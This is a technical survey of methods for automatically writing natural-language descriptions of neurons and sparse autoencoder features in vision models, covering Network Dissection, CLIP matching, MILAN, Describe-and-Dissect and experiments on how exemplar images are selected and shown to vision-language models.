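# Automated natural-language description of neurons in vision models

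## What a unit in a vision model is and what its description should predict

Automated natural-language description of neurons is a branch of interpretability research, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Software writes a short text, such as "dog faces" or "splashes of water", naming what one small component of an image model responds to. Researchers first did this by looking at the pictures that gave a component its highest values and writing down what those pictures had in common. That is feasible for a few dozen components, but the last stage of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, has 2,048, and a single layer of a common vision transformer has 3,072. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) compares description methods on these two layers.

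### Units and activation maps

A convolutional network (CNN) processes an image in layers. Each layer slides a set of small filters over the output of the layer before it, and each filter produces one number at every position. These numbers form the filter's activation map, a grid that follows the layout of the image, with high values where the filter's pattern appears and low values elsewhere. A layer with C filters outputs C maps. In the last stage of ResNet-50, each map has 7 × 7 cells for an input of 224 × 224 pixels, so a single cell covers a large part of the image. Researchers call a filter together with its map a channel or, more loosely, a neuron.

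The vision transformer has a different structure. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut the image into square patches and fed them to a transformer the way words are fed to a language model. With patches of 16 × 16 pixels, a 224 × 224 image yields 196 patches. Each patch becomes a vector, or token, and the network adds one extra token whose final state represents the whole image. In every layer, self-attention mixes information between tokens, and then a small two-layer network, the MLP, processes each token separately. The "Base" model has 12 layers. Each token has 768 numbers, which the MLP expands to 3,072 before shrinking them back to 768. Each of the 3,072 intermediate units is a neuron. A neuron has one value per token, so its values on the 196 patches also form a map, of 14 × 14 cells.

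*Unit* is a general term, which *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines broadly enough to include any scalar function of the network's input. This covers a channel whose activation map has been reduced to one number, a direction (a weighted sum of many neurons), and a feature of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, from which it can reconstruct the original activations. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the usual reason for using one, which is that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several things that seem unrelated. Attention heads fall outside the definition because their output is a vector.

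### From a probing set to a ranking

To find out what a unit responds to, a researcher runs a collection of images, the probing set, through the model and records the unit's activation on each one. A channel produces a whole map of activations for each image, so a summary function, usually the mean or the maximum, turns the map into one number. The maximum favours small objects, while the mean favours textures and scenes that fill the frame. Suppose one image produces a 7 × 7 map with a single cell at 9.8 and zeros everywhere else, and another produces a map with every cell at 1. The first image scores higher under the maximum (9.8 against 1) but lower under the mean (0.2 against 1).

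After this step, each unit has one number per image, and sorting these numbers ranks the images. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) uses the mean and notes that its probing set needs no labels, so any set of images will do. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) is typical in scale, recording activations on 50,000 images and keeping the top 20 as each unit's exemplars.

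The ranking is relative to the images in the set. If no picture contains a trumpet, a trumpet unit still has a top 20, made up of the images that activate it most. Oikarinen and colleagues recall a case from language models in which neurons looked interpretable on one dataset and seemed to do something completely different on another. They suspect that looking only at the highest activations partly caused this.

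### The function a description approximates

Oikarinen and colleagues treat a description as a readable approximation of the function from image to activation. It should let a reader work out both which images activate the unit and which do not. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) reports a unit in a scene classifier that activates on patches of grass near animals but not on grass alone. The description "grass" would fit every one of the unit's top images, but it approximates the function poorly because it predicts high activations on every empty lawn.

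The unit's effect on the model's output is a separate function, from the unit's activation to the output, with the rest of the network held fixed. It can be studied by changing the activation and observing how the output changes. A unit may respond consistently to snow while later layers make little use of its activation. The aircraft study warns that coherent-looking top images do not establish that a sparse autoencoder feature influences the model's behaviour, and that testing this requires an intervention.

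In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) set each channel of ResNet-50 to zero, one at a time, and measured the change in accuracy and loss on every validation image in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The 15 images that activated a channel most, the number Hernandez and colleagues use to describe a unit, accounted on average for 0.258% of the channel's total effect. The top tenth of all images accounted for only about 31%. So a description can be accurate about the images that activate a unit most and still cover very little of what the unit contributes.

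Simulation tests a description by giving a person or a second model only the description and some new images, and asking for a prediction of the unit's activation on each image. The closer the predictions come to the measured activations, the more faithful the description. The idea came from OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), in which GPT-4 wrote explanations for the neurons of GPT-2, a much smaller language model, and also scored them. Oikarinen and Weng apply the method to images and add the condition that the model that simulates should not be the one that wrote the description. A model that did both could misunderstand a word in the same way each time, and a wrong description would then score well.

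### Three borrowed tools

Most methods rely on large existing models built for other purposes, most heavily on CLIP. Radford, Kim and colleagues introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). It has two encoders, one that turns an image into a vector and one that turns a text into a vector of the same length. Radford and colleagues trained both on 400 million images from the internet and their accompanying texts. Each training step takes a batch of N image-text pairs, forms all N × N combinations, and adjusts both encoders to raise the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) of the N true pairs and lower that of the N² − N false ones. A photograph of a heron therefore ends up close to the words "a photo of a heron" in the shared vector space. CLIP can then classify images without further training by embedding the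 class names and picking the one nearest the image. It matched the original ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million training examples.

CLIP is useful for describing units because it can score any phrase against any image without anyone having to label anything. However, its training makes the texts in a batch compete for each image, even though most photographs show several things at once. Oikarinen and Weng therefore prefer SigLIP, a later model of the same type whose training treats each image-text pairing as a separate yes-or-no question.

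CLIP can only score text that someone supplies, whereas a vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and generates text. *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* (2026) describes the now-common design, in which a lightweight projector connects a vision encoder to a pretrained language model that produces the words. A researcher can give the VLM a grid of a unit's exemplars and ask what the pictures share. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, the grid also includes heatmaps of where the unit was active, and the VLM is asked whether the images share one visual feature or several unrelated ones. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) uses a VLM to propose candidate labels and a CLIP-type encoder to choose among them. The fluency of a description is not evidence that it is correct, because a VLM will produce a plausible sentence for nearly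 any grid.

Text-to-image models can generate pictures that a probing set lacks. A probing set contains only existing photographs, which may not include the one needed to settle a question about a unit. In *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes a concept, an image generator produces five pictures of it, and the unit's mean activation on those pictures becomes the concept's score, which informs the next proposal. One unit first labelled "pool table" turned out to respond more strongly to weightlifting. A low score is harder to interpret than a high one, since the generator may have depicted the concept badly.

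### Network Dissection

The first automatic method, *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), used none of these tools and relied instead on detailed human labels. Its dataset, Broden, merges several existing collections in which annotators had marked objects, parts, materials, textures and scenes, mostly pixel by pixel, and adds colour names by computer. A black pixel on a cat's leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black". *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), the extended version of the paper, reports a total of 1,197 concepts.

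The procedure treats each unit as if it were a detector that outlines one concept in an image. For unit k, Bau and colleagues collect the activations at every position of every image and find the threshold that only the top 0.5% exceed. They enlarge each activation map to the size of the labels and keep the region above the threshold, which gives a mask M. For a concept c the labels supply a second mask, L. The score is the intersection over union,

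IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|,

with both areas summed over the dataset. If the unit's mask covers 1,000 pixels, the concept covers 4,000 and they share 400, the score is 400 / 4,600, or about 0.087. The unit takes the label of its best-scoring concept, provided that the score is above 0.04.

The 0.04 cut-off looks low. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticizes it for this, adding that the original paper never explains the choice and that only a small fraction of units clear it even in the most interpretable network. In the worked example, the unit scores more than twice the cut-off even though 60% of its mask lies outside the concept. The mask's size partly accounts for the low cut-off. Because the mask covers only about 0.5% of positions, even a flawless unit for a concept that fills a tenth of all pixels could not score much above 0.05. The maximum possible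 score is far higher for small objects, so 0.04 is lenient for them. The house, dog, train, plant and airplane units that Bau and colleagues display on their project page score between 0.087 and 0.293. They also report that changing the cut-off affects how many units count as detectors but not how networks rank. This supports the comparison of networks more than it supports any single label.

An experiment in Network Dissection bears on whether single units deserve descriptions, so it matters for every later method. It replaced the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, with 256 random mixtures of the same units. The mixing is a rotation, so no information is lost and later layers could undo it. If concepts lay equally in all directions, the mixtures should have matched about as many concepts as the original units did. Instead, the number of distinct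 concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%.

The method's main limit is its vocabulary. A unit that responds to something absent from Broden gets a low score, however consistent its behaviour, and adding a concept requires new pixel labels. Hernandez and colleagues show a unit that responds to splashes of water, a concept with no clear equivalent in such a list. A 2020 version of Network Dissection replaced the human labels with a segmentation model, but as Oikarinen and Weng note in *CLIP-Dissect*, this still limits the method to concepts that the model can segment.

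### The order of work

Someone who wants to describe the units of a new model today goes through roughly these steps:

1. Choose a layer, run a probing set through the model and record every unit's activations.
2. Select exemplars for each unit.
3. Produce a description.
4. Test it on images that played no part in producing it, whether from a held-out set or from an image generator.
5. Score the predicted activations against the measured ones, and check for common errors such as a description that is too broad.
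6. Use the descriptions that hold up, for instance to find units in a classifier that respond to a spurious feature.

There are three main ways to carry out the third step. Captioning passes the exemplars to a model that writes a free-text description. Hernandez and colleagues did this with a captioner they trained on human annotations of units. CLIP matching compares the unit's activations across the probing set with the CLIP similarity between those images and each entry in a concept set, then picks the entry that fits best. The third way is to use an agent such as MAIA (summarised in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, 2025), a VLM with tools for collecting and cropping images, which tests hypotheses over several rounds before it gives an answer.

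## Choosing the images that stand for a unit

A model that describes a unit usually sees between five and fifty images from a probing set of many thousands. Its description can include anything those images share, even by coincidence, but cannot include what they leave out. Researchers often choose the images by habit. *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026), for instance, keeps the five strongest samples per unit to match an earlier paper. *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts* (Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper from Microsoft Research, tests several of these habits against alternatives.

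### The probing set

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran Network Dissection twice on the same scene classifier, changing only the probing set. They used ADE20k and Pascal, both part of Broden. Of 123 units that they labelled with both sets, 60 received very different concepts. Unit 239 was labelled "pool-table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal, while unit 9 got the near-synonyms "plant" and "potted-plant". The sets differ in content, with dogs appearing in 12% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images. Polysemantic units could explain some of the disagreement, but the concept from the other dataset usually scored below the 0.04 cut-off. They advise probing with images distributed like the model's training data.

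The quality of the probing images also affects how neurons are described. *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features* (2023) added faint random noise (standard deviation 0.05) to the images used to probe another scene classifier. In one late layer, this changed over 17% of the Network Dissection labels and over 40% of the descriptions written by MILAN, Hernandez and colleagues' captioner.

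### Reducing the map and marking the region

*Contrastive Semantic Projection* reduces a map to one number by taking the mean, both for convolutional channels and for sparse autoencoder features computed on every patch. Meissen and colleagues study only the token that represents the whole image. Each unit has a single value for that token, so they do not have to choose between the mean and the maximum, and their results do not show which is better.

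The map also shows where in the image the unit responds, and methods convey this in several ways. MILAN masks out the rest of the image. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) uses single patches. A captioner describes each patch, and a language model receives the captions with their activations, scaled from 0 to 10. In one prompt, a patch of sky and a green leaf each have a 6, grass has a 5, and a bird's wing has a 3. The list includes weak responses as well as strong ones, but the language model has no access to details that the captioner omitted.

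Marking the active region on the full image keeps its surroundings visible. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (*From Activation to Intervention*, 2026) compared two ways of marking it, a coloured heatmap and a contour around the active patches. They showed a VLM a unit's marked exemplars and two new, similar-looking bird photographs, and asked which of the two photographs activates the unit more. Over 1,000 pairs from 200 units, the VLM chose correctly 70.6% of the time with heatmaps and 67.0% with contours, where chance is 50%. The prompt should also explain what the marking is for. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) instructs its rater to describe the highlighted regions and not the whole image.

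Marking regions of an image cannot separate properties that occupy the same pixels. Gu and colleagues show two sparse autoencoder features that have nearly identical top images and active regions, though one encodes whether a pattern is present and the other encodes how dense it is.

### The design of the Microsoft comparison

Meissen and colleagues used three kinds of image: computer-rendered faces (SynthFace), tissue slides from patients with head and neck cancer (Hancock), and satellite images of ten European countries (BigEarthNet). Their units were sparse autoencoder features, 512 for the faces. For the faces and satellite images, they trained the autoencoders on DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model. For the slides, they used UNI2, a model specialised in tissue. GPT-4.1 wrote the descriptions. They repeated the work on the faces with Qwen3-VL, a smaller model with public weights.

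To score each description, they first draw up to 100 held-out images that activate the unit and up to 100 that do not. GPT-4.1 then uses the description to classify the concept as present or absent in each image. They compare these labels with the unit's actual state, on or off, and compute an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of "present" labels that are correct) with recall (the share of activating images labeled "present"). The published figures are consistent with averaging two F1 scores, one for "present" and one for "absent". Random labels score about 50%.

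As a check, the pipeline was run on directions trained to detect 14 known facial attributes. The generated descriptions scored 85.2% and the true names 88.2%. Most of the descriptions were right, though "dark hair" was described as "Visible natural hair (no head coverings)".

A correct description can get the same score as one that names a different concept that often appears with the true one. Meissen and colleagues themselves derive that if a unit tracks its true concept with an F1 of φ, and the true and wrong concepts each appear with probability c when the other is present, the wrong description scores about c × φ. For a unit that tracks sunglasses with an F1 of 0.95, the label "beach" would score 0.76 if 80% of images with sunglasses showed a beach and 80% of images with a beach showed sunglasses. A correct description of a less reliable unit could also score 0.76.

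GPT-4.1 also judges its own descriptions, which Oikarinen and Weng warn against. The Qwen3-VL results partly address this problem, because one model writes the descriptions and another judges them. Redrawing the test images changes the face scores slightly. Meissen and colleagues treat a difference as real if it exceeds 0.6 points for faces, 0.9 for tissue or 0.5 for satellite images.

### How many images, and in what layout

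Increasing the number of images from one to 24, the most that fit in one grid, raised F1 on all three datasets: from 48.2 to 60.9 on faces, from 64.3 to 68.1 on tissue and from 63.4 to 69.7 on satellite images. Eight images were enough for most of the gain, with scores of 59.3, 67.9 and 68.7 respectively. With a single image, the face descriptions were no better than guessing.

This holds for a VLM that looks at the images. Methods that average the images' CLIP embeddings can lose accuracy when the average includes weaker exemplars. In *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, going from 30 to 100 images per ResNet-50 unit worsened the labels from SemanticLens, one such method. The units' mean response to generated pictures of their labels fell from 28.2% to 24.2% of their maximum activation.

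The best layout depended on the data. For faces, two grids, one of activating and one of non-activating images, scored 59.9, while images sent one by one scored 56.1. Separate images scored 1.7 points higher than two grids on both tissue and satellite images. Meissen and colleagues attribute this to alignment. Rendered faces all sit in the same position, so a grid makes a local difference such as glasses easy to spot, whereas tissue and landscape images have no such shared position. Qwen3-VL was more sensitive to layout than GPT-4.1, dropping from 59.0 with two grids to 50.5 with separate images.

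### Which part of the activation range

Network Dissection uses only the top 0.5% of a unit's activations. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) divided each unit's non-zero activations into bands and searched for the best label in each. The labels changed from band to band, so a label from the top band only partly describes the unit.

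Meissen and colleagues tested choosing exemplars at random from the images that activate a unit, after discarding those below a given percentile. They compared this with taking the images that activate the unit most strongly, and with a selection rule from *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery* (Hoang, Vu and Thai, 2024). The table gives F1 in percent.

| Activating images drawn from | Faces, GPT-4.1 | Faces, Qwen3-VL | Tissue | Satellite |
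|---|---|---|---|---|
| top 90% | 59.3 | 58.6 | 68.8 | 70.8 |
| top 60% | 61.2 | 62.4 | 69.9 | 70.8 |
| top 50% | 62.0 | 64.0 | 69.5 | 71.2 |
| top 20% | 65.0 | 66.0 | 68.3 | 69.7 |
| top 10% | 64.9 | 66.4 | 68.3 | 67.9 |
| strongest images only | 64.1 | 64.6 | 63.6 | 65.0 |
| strongest, filtered by mutual similarity | 64.2 | 64.1 | 63.5 | 64.5 |

On the two real datasets, the images that activated a feature most strongly gave worse descriptions than every other selection except the filtered version of the same images. Meissen and colleagues offer two reasons. First, these images are often outliers. For example, a feature for "hypochromasia", or reduced staining of tissue, may respond most strongly to an empty slide, which has very little stain but does not represent the concept. Second, the strongest images tend to resemble one another, which gives the VLM less evidence about what the wider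 group has in common. The upper range works well on rendered faces because they contain few such outliers.

On tissue images, most of the drop in score comes from using only the images that activate the unit most strongly. These score 6.3 points below the best setting, while a random draw from the top tenth scores only 1.6 points below it. On satellite images, the decline starts further from the top.

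The rule in the last row was an attempt to remove outliers from the top images. Hoang and colleagues take a unit's 50 strongest images and keep the set of 36 with the smallest maximum distance between any two images in CLIP's embedding space. They shrink these into one grid and ask GPT-4V for the common concept. They added the filter because a polysemantic unit's top images may have no single theme, and because GPT-4V tended to refuse to answer when it could find none. On the first 100 units in the final layer of a ResNet-50, they obtained an interpretable concept for 99, compared with 11 for FALCON, an earlier method that explains only the units it classifies as interpretable. But final-layer units are an easy case because each one represents an ImageNet class.

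In the Microsoft comparison, the filter made almost no difference, with scores within half a point of those for the unfiltered strongest images in every column. Filtering for similarity removes stray images, but it also reduces variety, and it cannot help when the outliers resemble one another, as empty slides do. The test was not an exact replication, because Meissen and colleagues added non-activating images, which Hoang and colleagues do not show.

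### Images that do not activate the unit

Without such images, Hoang and colleagues' method gave the units for great white shark, tiger shark and hammerhead the same label, "sharks". The label fits each unit's exemplars, but nothing in the prompt showed that the other sharks activate that unit less.

Meissen and colleagues compared five options for negative images. The simplest were to show none or to draw them at random from images with low activation. Two nearest-neighbour variants shifted an exemplar's embedding along the unit's direction until the unit's activation was low, then retrieved the real image closest to the result, measuring distance either in the vision model's embedding space or across all the units' activations. The last option used a diffusion model to generate a pair of images from the shifted embeddings, ideally two versions of one scene that differ only in the unit's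 concept. Scores are again F1 in percent and are comparable only within this table.

| Non-activating images | Faces, GPT-4.1 | Faces, Qwen3-VL | Tissue | Satellite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 62.0 | 52.9 | 67.8 | 67.3 |
| random | 65.9 | 66.9 | 68.4 | 69.6 |
| nearest neighbour, by activations | 58.6 | 58.7 | 64.1 | 61.7 |
| nearest neighbour, by embedding | 59.7 | 59.0 | 63.4 | 61.8 |
| generated counterfactual | 67.2 | 64.7 | 60.5 | 65.2 |

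Generated counterfactuals performed best only on faces, and only with GPT-4.1. Glasses and hats are local additions that a generator can remove without changing the rest of the face. For a satellite feature such as "open water", the water fills the image, so removing it means generating a different landscape, and the two images then differ in everything. On both real datasets, counterfactuals did worse than using no negatives. Training the generator also took about three and a half days on four A100 processors.

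The poor performance of real near-pairs is more surprising. Meissen and colleagues conclude that real images that differ only in the target concept are rare. A retrieved neighbour therefore differs from the exemplar in some incidental way, and the VLM may describe that difference.

*Contrastive Semantic Projection* reports the opposite effect. It pairs each exemplar with the most similar image, by CLIP embedding, that activates the unit below its average. Adding these contrastive images to the prompt made labels correlate better with the units' activations for all but one of the VLMs tested, with the largest gain over 18%. They also helped on photographs of skin lesions, but that comparison was with no negatives, so random images might have done as well. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* also requires the retrieved image to activate the unit weakly, while the formula that Meissen and colleagues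 publish does not. Some of their "negatives" may therefore have contained the concept, which would account for part of the drop.

Gu and colleagues provide separate evidence for ordinary negatives. In their test with pairs of bird photographs, descriptions written from top images alone led to the right choice 62.9% of the time. Adding the images with the lowest activation raised this to 67.3%. They also generated contrasting pictures by raising and lowering the unit's activation and decoding the result. Adding these to the top images alone raised accuracy to 64.7%, but adding them to the top and low-activation images together gave no improvement (67.1%).

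### Working defaults

For a new model, the results support these starting points, with varying strength:

- **Probing set.** Use held-out images that resemble the training data. Ramaswamy and colleagues show that labels depend on the set, which is a good reason for caution, but they do not show that a matched set yields more accurate labels.
- **Pooling and marking.** None of these experiments compares mean with maximum, so choose by the size of the features of interest. Overlay a heatmap on the full image, a choice that rests on one experiment with birds.
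- **Number.** Show about 24 activating images, or eight if cost matters. This is the best-supported default, since it held on every dataset and for both VLMs.
- **Range.** Draw at random from the upper half of the activating images, and move towards the top tenth only for clean, uniform data. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) used the top tenth, with 25 activating and 25 non-activating samples per feature, though its describing model read only text.
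- **Negatives.** Add random images with low activation. They beat showing none on faces and satellite images, and the difference on tissue was too small to count.
- **Layout.** Use two grids for aligned images and separate images otherwise, after a trial on a few units.

Writing two descriptions from different negatives and keeping the higher-scoring one can also help. On the 512 face features, the higher of the two scores averaged 72.1, compared with 65.9 for random negatives alone and 67.2 for generated negatives alone. Part of that gain is luck, because the higher of two noisy scores is biased upwards, so the chosen description needs to be scored again on new test images.

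## Captioning the images that activate a unit

A unit's description has to name what several image regions have in common, whereas an ordinary image captioner describes one whole picture. The shared feature may be a colour, an edge or a spatial relation that an ordinary caption would leave out. MILAN, the first method to write free-text descriptions of units, uses a captioner trained for this purpose. Later methods rely on general-purpose models. Some caption each exemplar separately and have a language model merge the captions, while others show all the exemplars to a VLM at once.

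### How MILAN chooses its words

In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez and colleagues represent a unit by the 15 images that activate it most. A mask on each image marks the region where the unit's activation is in the top 1% of its values.

The captioner adapts Show, Attend and Tell, an image-description model from 2015. A ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet first turns each exemplar into feature maps at five depths, which give the captioner information about colours and textures as well as objects. The mask, shrunk to the size of each map, removes everything outside the active region, and summing what remains yields one vector per exemplar. Because the mask acts on the feature maps and not on the pixels, some information about the surroundings remains. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, then writes the description one word at a time. Before each word, it computes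 a new weighted average of the 15 vectors, so it produces a single phrase for the whole set.

This captioner estimates p(d | E), the probability that a person shown the exemplars E would write the description d. A phrase can be probable simply because people use it for many units. MILAN therefore adds a language model, trained only on the text of human descriptions, that estimates p(d), the probability of d for any unit at all. The final score is

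score(d) = log p(d | E) − λ log p(d), with λ = 0.2.

The table below uses invented numbers for a unit that responds to grass near animals. The last three columns give the score for different values of λ.

| Candidate | Log-probability given the exemplars | Log-probability overall | λ = 0 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| animals | −2.0 | −1.5 | −2.0 | −1.7 | −0.5 |
| grass around animals | −2.3 | −8.0 | −2.3 | −0.7 | 5.7 |
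| grass animals around around | −6.0 | −20.0 | −6.0 | −2.0 | 14.0 |

Without the subtraction, "animals" scores higher than "grass around animals" because it is the slightly more probable caption. But "animals" is a common phrase for units of all kinds, and these exemplars make it a little less likely than usual, while they make "grass around animals" about 300 times more likely. Subtracting the overall log-probability accounts for this difference, so at λ = 0.2 "grass around animals" scores −0.7 and "animals" scores −1.7.

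At λ = 1 the score equals the pointwise mutual information between description and exemplars, which gives MILAN its name. This score is a poor guide because it favours any rare string, and in the table the garbled phrase scores highest. Hernandez and colleagues found that the full subtraction produced clumsy text, since it penalises common function words such as "the". A small λ is enough to separate two good captions of similar probability. With these numbers, "grass around animals" scores higher than "animals" once λ passes 0.05, and the garbled phrase scores highest only above 0.31.

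As a second safeguard, MILAN reranks only 50 candidate phrases. It generates them by beam search, which extends many partial phrases in parallel and keeps the 50 to which the captioner assigns the highest probability at each step. This excludes most garbled strings, but also informative descriptions to which the captioner assigns a low probability. On four networks left out of the training data, the reranked descriptions agreed better with human ones than those chosen by the captioner alone, though the difference was tiny on one network.

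### The human descriptions behind MILAN

Hernandez and colleagues collected a dataset, MILANNOTATIONS, by showing people the masked exemplars of about 20,000 units from seven networks. They needed it because existing caption collections such as MS COCO describe the scene in a single image, so they could not teach a captioner to find what 15 regions share. Four of the networks are image classifiers: AlexNet and the much deeper ResNet-152, with one version of each trained on ImageNet and one on Places365, a collection of scene photographs. Two are versions of BigGAN, an image generator, and together account for 43% of the units. The last is DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels, which contributes 1,200 units, the first 100 from each of its 12 MLP layers.

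For each unit, three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, each wrote one sentence summarising everything inside the highlighted regions. They were told that the regions might all show the same thing or several different things, and were asked not to mention the highlighting. Workers needed an approval rate of at least 95% on earlier tasks and had to pass a short test in which they picked the best description for two units. Each description took about 30 seconds and paid $0.08, so the full set of some 60,000 took about 500 hours and cost roughly $4,900 in wages.

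The workers often chose very different words for the same images. They described one ResNet-152 unit as "chains, poles and animals", "long, thin objects" and "brown snakes". All three can be fair summaries of the same 15 regions, because some people list the objects, some name the shape and some pick the most striking example. Training a captioner on all three gives it no information about which best predicts the unit's activations, because the workers saw only images that activated the unit.

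MILAN can in principle write any phrase, but its descriptions are shorter and less varied than the human ones it learned from. On units held out from training, its descriptions averaged 2.7 words, compared with 4.5 for the human ones. They contained about 1,000 distinct words, compared with 4,600, and adjectives were twice as common in them. Hernandez and colleagues also warn that the captioner may behave unexpectedly on images far from its training data, which matters for anyone describing a model that processes tissue slides or satellite images.

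### Describe-and-Dissect

*Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) introduces Describe-and-Dissect, a method that does not use the training data. It connects existing models in three steps, and a user can replace any of these models when a better one appears.

The method begins by adding crops to the probing set. For a strongly activating image, an algorithm finds the threshold that best separates high from low values in the unit's activation map, draws boxes around the regions above it, and cuts out the largest ones. The network then processes each crop as a separate image, and the crops and full images with the highest mean activation become the exemplars. Bai and colleagues keep the full images because a crop can remove too much context. For one early ResNet-50 unit, the crops showed only the colour blue, while the full images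 showed an aquatic theme.

Next, BLIP, a ready-made captioner, describes each exemplar, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo turns the captions into candidate labels. GPT-3.5 first removes unnecessary detail from each caption. It must then produce a label of one to five words that covers most, but not necessarily all, of the similarities between the captions. The prompt includes two worked examples, one of which combines captions about a girl in a red tractor, a toy car on a red ottoman and a red dress into "red-themed scenes". Merging the captions is essential because a caption of one image cannot show what the set has in common. Without merging, a unit that responds to the colour orange was labelled "pile of oranges", which fitted only one of its exemplars.

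GPT-3.5 Turbo generates five candidate labels per unit. In the last step, the image generator Stable Diffusion produces ten pictures for each label, and the network processes all 50. The method ranks the labels by how strongly their best five pictures activate the unit, then combines this rank with the similarity between the generated pictures and the exemplars. For one unit, this step changed the label from "Visual Elements" to "colorful festive settings". Across 200 ResNet-50 units, it raised the average human rating from 3.84 to 3.97 out of 5, with no change in the earliest layer. Because the gain is modest, Bai and colleagues suggest skipping this step when computation is limited. The full method takes about 39 seconds per unit on one V100 graphics card, or 22 hours for the 2,048 channels in the last stage of ResNet-50.

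The main weakness of this method is that GPT-3.5 Turbo chooses the words without access to the images. If BLIP's captions omit contrast or the position of an object, GPT-3.5 Turbo cannot recover that information. Such properties are common in early layers, and Bai and colleagues expect the method to miss them there. When they replaced BLIP with its successor, BLIP-2, most labels stayed similar, but BLIP-2 missed some simple patterns that BLIP had caught.

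The evidence that a stronger language model improves the labels is also weak. On 26 units in the final layer, where the correct label is the name of an ImageNet class, replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 Turbo raised the average similarity between label and class name from 0.14 to 0.45. But the GPT-3.5 Turbo version averaged 0.46 across all 1,000 units in that layer, so the 26 units may have been ones on which it did badly.

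Researchers still caption images first and summarise the captions afterwards. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, from September 2026, uses Gemma4-12b, a small language model, to summarise captions of single patches. One caption describes a patch of sky in four sentences and ends by describing its serene and peaceful atmosphere, which the unit is unlikely to respond to. Bai and colleagues simplify their captions before summarising them to avoid this kind of detail.

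*Letting the neural code speak* (2026), a study of visual neurons in monkeys, gives Gemini 3.0 Pro detailed captions of the 15 images that activate a neuron most and the 15 that activate it least, and asks it what distinguishes the two groups. The paper argues for using captions because VLMs have trouble comparing many images at once, whereas language models are good at comparing many texts. This argument was stronger when VLMs were weaker. Meissen and colleagues found that GPT-4.1's descriptions kept improving with more images in a grid, up to 24. A fair test would use current models to describe the same units both from captions and directly from images. Bai and colleagues came close to this when they replaced both BLIP and GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4o, but they compared only a few examples. The labels were often similar, and the original method's labels were better where BLIP had captioned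 the images better.

### Giving the exemplars to a VLM

Many recent studies skip the captions and instead put a unit's exemplars into one prompt, ask a general VLM what the images share, and use the answer as the description. The prompt is most of the method, and prompts differ in ways that affect the answer.

*Contrastive Semantic Projection* gives the open-weight model InternVL3 a 3 × 3 grid of exemplars and asks for exactly three concepts that all nine images share, each at most four words long. A concept may be an object class, a property, a style or an action. This strict format suits the goal of collecting candidates for a later selection step. But if one image is an outlier, a concept that fits all nine has to be broader than the right one, and the model can't answer that the images share nothing.

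The prompt can include a second grid of contrastive images, in which case the VLM is asked to name concepts that appear in the first grid but not the second. For 200 sparse autoencoder features with three labels each, adding this grid raised the number of distinct labels from 390 to 529 out of 600 and the average label length from 10.7 to 13.1 characters. The VLM needs no training on units, but it must be able to use the field's vocabulary. For skin lesions, the open models gave generic, non-medical labels, so the study used GPT-5.2 instead.

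In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, if the VLM finds no single feature shared by the exemplars, it explains why instead of naming one. This should make it less likely to invent a common theme.

In November 2026, Gu and colleagues asked GPT-5.6-Terra to describe each unit with one full sentence instead of a label. They showed the model each exemplar twice, as the original photograph and with a heatmap in which redder areas mean higher activation. They asked for the visual property that the heatmaps consistently highlight, in as much detail as the images support, including colour, texture, shape, location and body part. This detail matters for bird photographs, where "bird" would be true of every unit. They also told the model not to mention the heatmaps or its reasoning.

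Marking the active region still involves a trade-off. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) showed VLMs the top five images for each sparse autoencoder feature, either with a heatmap or with all inactive patches hidden. They then generated pictures from each description and measured how often these pictures activated the feature more than a random photograph did. With Gemma 3, the figure was 79% for heatmaps and 72% for hidden patches. InternVL3 showed almost no difference. But the VLM sometimes describes the surroundings, which heatmaps leave visible. Ferrando and colleagues also examined 300 features on which their methods disagreed most. With heatmaps, Gemma 3 named an animal for 125 features that seemed to track the background, compared with 23 when the inactive patches were hidden. These were extreme cases, so the error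 is rarer overall.

### Describing a feature without any exemplars

Ferrando and colleagues also tested a way to write the description without the probing set, using the vision encoder and language model that are already connected in a VLM. They give the VLM a blank white image and, partway through the encoder, add the direction of one sparse autoencoder feature to the vector at every position. They then prompt the VLM to describe the image. Because the image is blank, the language model describes the added feature.

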